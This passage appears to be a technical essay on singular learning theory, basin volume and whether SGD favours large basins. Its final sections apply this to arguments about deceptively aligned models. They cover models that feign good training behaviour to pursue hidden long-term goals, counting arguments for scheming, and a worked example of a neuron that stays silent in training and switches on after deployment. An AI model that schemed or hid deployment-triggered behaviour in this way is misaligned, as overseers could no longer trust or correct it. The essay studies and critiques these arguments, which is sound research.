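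Rescaling is an invertible change of coordinates. It multiplies every behavioral gradient by the same invertible matrix, which changes their lengths but cannot make independent gradients dependent, so the rank stays the same. It also multiplies small volumes by a fixed factor, which changes the constant c but not the exponent. For example, multiplying a unit's outgoing weight by 10 and dividing its incoming weight and bias by 10 reduces nearby volumes tenfold. Lau and colleagues proved that λ is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

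Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, thought this objection proved less than people assumed, because rescaling also changes the gradients that training follows, and in practice nobody rescales a network during training. He criticized curvature for a different reason, which is that with a softmax output, large weights can flatten the loss whether or not the network has found a better rule. In logistic regression on MNIST, increasing the penalty on large weights raised validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1% but also raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8.

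### What the theory proves, and at what tolerance

The main theorem concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings (the prior) and reweights it by how well each setting predicts the data. After n examples, a basin's share of the probability is proportional to e^(−F), where

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

L is the average loss per example at the bottom of the basin, and smaller terms are left out. Between two basins with equal loss, the one with lower λ is eventually favored, by a factor that grows as n raised to the difference in λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes how this can cause a sudden switch between basins at a critical number of examples. If the losses differ, the nL term eventually outweighs the other, so the basin with lower loss is favored.

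Under a uniform prior, if the loss in the table is the average per example, the trough overtakes the bowl only after about 785,000 examples. In a reply to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a post critical of Hessian-based measures, one defender of the theory wrote that its predictions already hold at around 200 examples. That may be true of particular models, but it isn't true in general, as the trough and the bowl show.

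The theorem uses a loss averaged over the whole data distribution, while Hebbar's manifolds come from k fixed examples. Carroll notes in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* that the theorem also requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks don't generally satisfy this, though Carroll expects the results to extend to them. SGD is not a Bayesian learner, so the theorem doesn't settle link 4.

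Bushnaq and colleagues proposed measuring the exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of in the limit. Their example is L = c²w² + w⁴ with c small. The two terms are equal at w = c, not at c^¼ as they write. The loss there is 2c⁴, so the exponent changes near ε = c⁴. The half-width is about ε^¼ well above that tolerance, giving an exponent of ¼, and about √ε/c well below it, giving an exponent of ½. For c = 0.1, the exponent is 0.26 at ε = 0.01 and 0.495 at ε = 10⁻⁶. A slight curvature therefore determines λ but has almost no effect on the basin at a tolerance of 0.01.

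### Bits instead of volume

A network in a large basin also takes fewer bits to describe, because its parameters need less precision. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) made this exact for codes in which a sender transmits a model and then the data encoded with that model. They proved that, for n examples, some code of this kind is only about λ log n longer than the best possible code. A lower λ therefore means a shorter description, which supports Hebbar's search for a measurable kind of simplicity.

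They then argued less formally that rounding N weights while keeping the loss within ε takes about (λ/N) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. The argument compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the basin, but a cube may not fit inside a long, thin basin of equal volume. For two weights a and b with loss L = a² and ε = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives a grid spacing of 0.1, although a can move only 0.01 either way from zero before the loss exceeds ε.

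Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number increased linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). The formula instead predicts that the number of bits, the logarithm of the number of levels, should be linear in λ. These two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, so the result is better evidence that the number of levels and λ are closely associated than that the formula is correct. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates of λ are sensitive to the settings used and probably differ from the true values.

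### Estimating λ and volume in real networks

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by moving the parameters randomly near a trained solution and measuring the average rise in loss. With the right scaling, each quadratic direction adds ½ to the result and each quartic direction adds ¼. They tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct values are known from theory.

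Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the basin's volume itself. They start at the trained parameters, choose a random direction, and search for the distance r at which the change in the network's behavior reaches a cutoff, measured by KL divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities. In N dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. Some parameters don't affect the network's outputs on the data, which would make the volume infinite, so they weight each region by its probability under the distribution used to initialize the parameters.

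For Pythia 31M, with a cutoff of 0.01 nats, they estimated the chance that a random draw lands in the trained network's neighborhood as 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or a factor of about 10¹² per parameter. This number depends on how far training moved the weights as well as on flatness. A single weight that training has moved ten standard deviations from its initial average lowers the probability by a factor of about 10²².

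The method is also known to underestimate volume by a large factor. Suppose a basin has 1,000 directions, 500 with a half-width of 1 and 500 with a half-width of 0.01. The volume depends on the geometric mean of the half-widths, which is 0.1. But nearly every random direction has a large component along the narrow directions, so the search stops at a distance of about 0.014, and the estimate is too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰. Averaging a few thousand samples doesn't help, because the directions that would correct the average almost never turn up. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often along weights whose gradients have been small. They treat larger estimates as better because overestimates are very unlikely, but they don't know how far the best estimates are from the true volume.

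Comparisons between networks may still be informative if the differences are larger than the errors. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier of 3.4 million parameters normally, and a "poisoned" one that was also trained to do badly on a held-out set. Both fit the training data. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume became the smaller one at about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit, and was still smaller at the end. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* uses a similar estimator with 500 random directions, but the trends were already visible with 50.

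As they varied the cutoff ε, the estimated volume scaled roughly as ε^(N/2), as it would for a bowl with no flat directions. This seems to contradict the idea that networks have many flat directions. They suggest that the choice of KL divergence or the weighting by initial probability may explain the result, but the sampling could also produce it. For L = a² in the plane, a direction at 45 degrees reaches the cutoff at r = √(2ε), so the area estimated from r² is proportional to ε, while the true area is proportional to √ε. Unless a sample lies almost exactly along a flat direction, it gives the exponent N/2 however many flat directions there are.

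Scherlis and Belrose want the volume because they compare networks at finite cutoffs, where the constant c matters as well as λ. In an online exchange, a defender of λ argued that an extra dimension always outweighs any constant in the limit, and that constants would have to be enormous to matter in practice. Another participant replied that the constant's relative importance falls only as one over the logarithm of the amount of data, and that a 301-dimensional sphere isn't clearly "bigger" than a 300-dimensional one with a much larger radius.

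The reply is right when the basins differ by only a few flat dimensions. Suppose one basin has 300 steep directions, and another has 299 equally steep ones and a flat direction of half-width 1. Making the first basin 10% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 2.6 × 10¹², which outweighs the flat direction at any tolerance above about 10⁻²⁵. But if 30 of the second basin's 300 directions were flat, they would multiply its volume by 10³⁰ at ε = 0.01, making it far larger than the first. Link 3 therefore depends on what share of a network's directions become flat when it discards information, compared with how much the widths of the other directions vary between solutions.

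## How to judge whether training prefers larger basins, and what that says about deception

The fourth link in Hebbar's argument is that SGD favors larger basins. The direct way to test this is to train the same network many times from different starting points, sort the solutions by type, and compare each type's frequency with the volume it occupies. The geometry of a single solution cannot establish the link, because it is a claim about which solutions training finds.

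When he published, Hebbar was already running experiments on this with networks of about 20 parameters and four data points. Neither the dimension of the solution manifold nor the complexity of the circuit predicted well which solution training would find. In an update written two days before the post went up, he reported further evidence against the theory, finding that more overparameterized networks reached solutions with unusually low Hessian rank less often. Yet these networks generalized more consistently across runs, toward something that looked natural but that no simple circuit could model. Hebbar suspected a connection with the theory of infinitely wide networks.

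That theory could explain both observations. In a very wide network, the behavioral gradients hardly change during training, so the network behaves like a linear model. G then keeps its rank from the random starting point, normally k, and gradient descent goes to the solution nearest that point, whatever the size of its basin. Musat's two-weight model also went first to the nearest solution, (0, 2). But a network of 20 parameters is far from infinitely wide, so this is only a possible explanation.

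### Many small basins can outweigh a large one

In the comments, Hebbar said his post had neglected the number of solution manifolds, the basin's width in the directions that aren't flat, and the distance from the origin. He thought the number of manifolds mattered most.

If ten neurons in a layer all do different things, reordering them gives up to 10! = 3,628,800 copies of the basin, all computing the same function. If the neurons are identical, reordering them changes nothing, so there is only one copy. At a tolerance of 0.01, replacing a direction with h = 1 by a flat one of half-width 1 makes a basin ten times larger, so the extra copies can outweigh six such replacements. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they can outweigh only three.

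A commenter compared this to asymptotic equipartition, a result from information theory. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 heads in a row is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 100 flips with 60 heads. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, so getting 60 heads in any order is far more likely than getting all heads. Hebbar thought the explanation was roughly right.

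Link 4 is therefore more plausible as a claim about the total volume of all basins of a given kind. That version is also harder to refute, because if training keeps finding small basins of one kind, there might be so many of them that their total volume is large.

### Comparing training with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues tested a version of the claim that includes the number of basins. They estimated how often training with SGD to zero error produces a given function, and compared this with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is its share of the random parameter draws that fit the training data. The two correlated well, and the same tiny fraction of functions dominated both. They concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser".

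In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko object that this conclusion depends on strong assumptions, such as infinite width. They also describe two later experiments that seemed to contradict each other. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fit its training data, and found that such networks did worse on new data than SGD-trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how low-loss volume is distributed. In many of their models, the volume was concentrated in networks whose test performance was similar to that of SGD-trained ones or better. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because drawing random weights until a network fits becomes too slow with more, while Yang and colleagues used large training sets.

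Pakman and colleagues therefore tried sizes in between: 30, 300 and 600 images. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so that volume is simply the number of networks. They explored these networks with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The strength of the avoidance needed to even out the visits shows how many networks have each combination. Among networks that fit the training data perfectly, the most common test accuracy is what random sampling would almost always give. For their base architecture, the test accuracies in percent were:

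| Training set | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Three architectures, two datasets and two training methods give 12 comparisons between training and random sampling. The gap between the two narrowed in all 12 when the number of images increased from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600 images, it narrowed in eight and widened in four, and at 600 it was still between 5 and 14 percentage points. The noise in SGD doesn't explain the gap, because gradient descent on the full training set beat SGD in 16 of 18 cases.

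With little data, then, training reaches networks that random sampling would almost never find. Volume better predicts which networks training finds as the data grow, at least up to 600 images. These experiments don't test Hebbar's dimension count, because weights that can only be +1 or −1 have no flat directions.

### Larger basins that generalize worse

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured all the basins using only the loss on a small subset. A network trained on all of MNIST also fits 1% of it, so it is one of the solutions that training on the 1% could have found. On MNIST and the image dataset CIFAR10, the networks trained on the small subset had larger basins than those trained on more data, as link 4 predicts. They also generalized much worse, so a preference for large basins can lead training away from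 the solutions that generalize best.

The exceptions were modular arithmetic and a task of classifying points on a spiral, where training sometimes found smaller basins than the ones from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be enough small basins to hide the preference for volume, but they did not count them. Hebbar accepted the same explanation for his own runs. Fan and colleagues also found that grokking, where a network generalizes long after it has fit its training data, involves a steady move from a flat minimum to a sharp one. Their optimizer included weight decay, which can move a network along or between low-loss regions for reasons unrelated to volume.

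EleutherAI, an AI research group, also tested whether volume predicts learning on modular addition. Networks with one activation function had similar local volumes to networks with another, but grokked more often. This is weak evidence against link 4, which is about regions within one network's parameter space and not about differences between architectures.

### A case where training provably finds the flattest solution

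Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, proved a result that looks close to Hebbar's claim. Their network adds up the outputs of m neurons, f(x) = Σⱼ φ(θⱼ·x), with no trainable second layer. The training method is label-noise SGD, which here means gradient descent with fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. The theorem requires:

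- an activation function φ whose first and third derivatives are positive, plus a technical condition on its second derivative (the cube z³ is also allowed)
- linearly independent inputs, so there can't be more examples than input dimensions
- a sufficiently small step size

Under these conditions, training very probably gets as close as desired to zero loss and to the smallest total curvature of any zero-loss solution. At that minimum, every neuron receives the same input, φ⁻¹(y/m), on an example with label y.

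An example with two neurons shows why the loss is flatter when the neurons are equal. Each neuron applies φ(z) = z³ + z, the input has length 1, and the label is 4. If both neurons receive 1, each outputs 2, and the total curvature is 2(4² + 4²) = 64. If one receives 0, the other must receive about 1.38 to output 4 by itself, and the total curvature is about 92.

Because a neuron's input depends only on the label, two examples with the same label have identical hidden activations. This is information loss in Hebbar's sense, but it occurs without low rank. The gradient for neuron j on input x is φ′(θⱼ·x)x, and since the inputs are independent and φ′ is positive, G has rank k at every point, so all the solutions have the same number of flat directions. The solution that loses information is the flattest because the loss curves less in its other directions. The theorem therefore supports a connection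 between flatness and information loss, but not links 1 and 2.

It also doesn't show that ordinary SGD behaves this way. Once every training error is zero, the gradient is zero and ordinary SGD stops moving. Label noise keeps the parameters moving, and Gatmiry and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that they then drift toward lower curvature.

### Hubinger's argument for deception

Hubinger's 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers models capable enough to understand exactly what their training rewards. Suppose training reliably finds the simplest solution, whatever happens early on. Hubinger pictures a model as having a world model, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. Every successful model needs roughly the same first two parts, so the comparison comes down to the goal:

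- A model that directly shares the intended goal has to store all of it.
- A model that aims to do whatever its designers want has to store a correct pointer to what they want.
- A deceptive model can store any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out for itself that it should perform well in training for now.

The third option doesn't become more complex as the intended goal does, so Hubinger expects training to favor it when the intended goal is complicated. He also gives a counting version of the argument, in which there are more deceptive models because almost any long-term goal will do. The two versions rest on description length and counting, not on Hebbar's result, and connecting either one to basin size would require a further argument.

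An audience member objected that a deceptive model must be more complex, since it has its own goal and also has to model its training. Hubinger replied that the extra reasoning happens in the activations and doesn't have to be stored in the weights. This reasoning makes the model slower, and he accepted that a preference for fast computation would count against deception. But he doubted such a preference would survive in practice. In one experiment on translation models, those just large enough to fit their training data had the worst test loss.

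Hubinger leaned only "a little bit" toward the view that training finds the simplest solution. His evidence for it included work by Mingard and colleagues. But copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently, which is evidence against it. If the course of training does matter, he still expects deception, but for a different reason. Giving a model's existing goals a longer time horizon is a small change that immediately improves its training performance, while specifying the intended goal correctly takes many steps.

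In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger explain that if early learning strongly affects the result, no theory like Hebbar's, based only on the finished solutions, can predict which solution is more likely. Predicting that would require working through the order in which the network learns things. The benefit is that checks and corrections partway through training would be more likely to last.

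### Simple goals and free parameters

The connection between deception and basins comes from people other than Hebbar. In his comment on Hebbar's post, Shah wrote that if SGD does prefer flatter basins, one might hope to learn what policies it tends to find, "e.g. deceptive vs not". He was explaining why the subject could matter, and did not predict whether deceptive or non-deceptive policies would have flatter basins.

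An October 2022 post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, applies reasoning like Hebbar's to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent crosses an obstacle course to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the end. "Go to the end" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so it should take fewer parameters to specify and leave more of them free. SGD should then find the simpler goal more easily. The post suggests training a few hundred copies of a network and estimating the dimension of the solutions, but reports no such measurements.

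Such a measurement might not separate the two goals. If networks with either goal produce the same actions on every training level, they can lie on a single solution manifold, just as (0, 2) and (1, 1) lie on one line in the two-weight model. The manifold's dimension is then the same for both goals, so the comparison depends on how much of the manifold each one occupies.

One commenter suspected it would be better to think about "kinetics rather than energetics", meaning which heuristics a network learns first and how strongly the early gradients push toward each. The training data also matter. According to a comment on another post, placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix the CoinRun agent.

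### Does counting models say anything about volume?

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) presents a counting argument like Hubinger's: many different goals would lead a model to scheme, while non-schemers need fairly specific ones, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith thinks this idea underlies much of the case for expecting schemers. He finds the separate argument from simplicity less persuasive because the benefits seem small to him. They could well be small, since if a world model already contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, pointing to any one of them takes only 50 bits.

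Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove neural networks can't generalize. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Of all the functions that fit those examples, the fraction that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute, yet the network generalized. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else, so such networks do exist. SGD evidently doesn't choose uniformly among functions.

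Alex Turner agreed in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), and wrote that repairing the argument would require asking how much of parameter space leads to scheming. Hubinger accepted that counting functions doesn't work but said he had always meant counting parameter settings, or programs. Turner didn't believe that anyone understood parameter space well enough to do this. A commenter on Turner's post quoted the question session after the talk, where Hubinger had said that by "model space" he usually meant either the weights or the functions.

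Counting parameter settings avoids the objection about addition. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post explained that a simple specification leaves more bits free to take any value. In a 20-bit program, a rule that takes 5 bits can be written in 2¹⁵ ways, and one that takes 15 bits in only 2⁵. Settings that implement a simple rule that generalizes can therefore outnumber those that implement a complicated one that doesn't. The free bits are the discrete counterpart of Hebbar's free dimensions. But the conclusion then depends on how many parameters a real network needs for each goal, which nobody in this exchange had measured.

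The dispute continued in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), which compares it to a puzzle about random chords of a circle. The chance that a chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one chooses the random chord. A commenter answered that safe goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of sampling AI systems. The reply was that very few possible DNA sequences produce animals with legs, but evolution regularly produces such animals. For neural networks, the question is again about link 4 and how training selects among possible networks.

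### What information loss would predict about deception

Hebbar's argument doesn't clearly favor deceptive or honest models. A deceptive model may need fewer parameters for its goal, which leaves more of them free. But it must keep track of whether it is in training, which an honest model can discard. If the evidence of being in training varies between training inputs, a deceptive model has to distinguish inputs that an honest one could merge, so its gradients should tend to be more independent. Hubinger's reply that the extra reasoning is only in the activations doesn't answer this point, because information loss is about activations.

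A deployment detector doesn't raise λ if it stays off throughout training. For example, we can add a neuron v·ReLU(ws + b) to a network that already fits its data, where s is a cue that lies between 0 and 1 in training and equals 2 after deployment. If the neuron is off for every training input, its gradients are zero and v, w and b are all free to vary, whether or not it turns on after deployment. Settings that change the network's behavior after deployment therefore lie on the same solution manifold as settings that don't, with the same rank and the same λ. If w and b are uniform between −1 and 1, a sixth of the settings that keep the neuron off in training turn it on at s = 2. This neuron has no goals, so it isn't deceptively aligned, but the example shows that networks with the same λ can behave very differently after deployment.

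### Converting a difference in λ to bits

If deceptive and honest solutions lie in different basins, it would be useful to know how much larger one kind of basin is than the other. Hubinger described the problem as being some number of bits "underwater", where each bit doubles the odds of deception. He thought 10 bits might be manageable, perhaps by combining several models, but 10,000 might require fundamentally different training.

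Suppose the deceptive basin's λ is lower by 5 and the constant factors are equal. At ε = 10⁻⁴, its volume is larger by a factor of (10⁴)⁵ = 10²⁰, or about 66 bits. At ε = 0.01, the same gap in λ makes it larger by about 33 bits. Hubinger's 10 bits correspond to a gap in λ of about 0.75 at ε = 10⁻⁴, and his 10,000 bits to a gap of about 750.

The constant factors are unlikely to be equal. Making a basin 10% wider in each of 300 directions adds 41 bits. The volume estimates are also still much too rough. In the earlier example with 1,000 directions, random sampling underestimated the volume by about 2,800 bits. Even an exact ratio would give the odds of deception only if it covered all the basins of each kind and SGD reached them in proportion to their volume. SGD did not do so in Pakman and colleagues' experiments.
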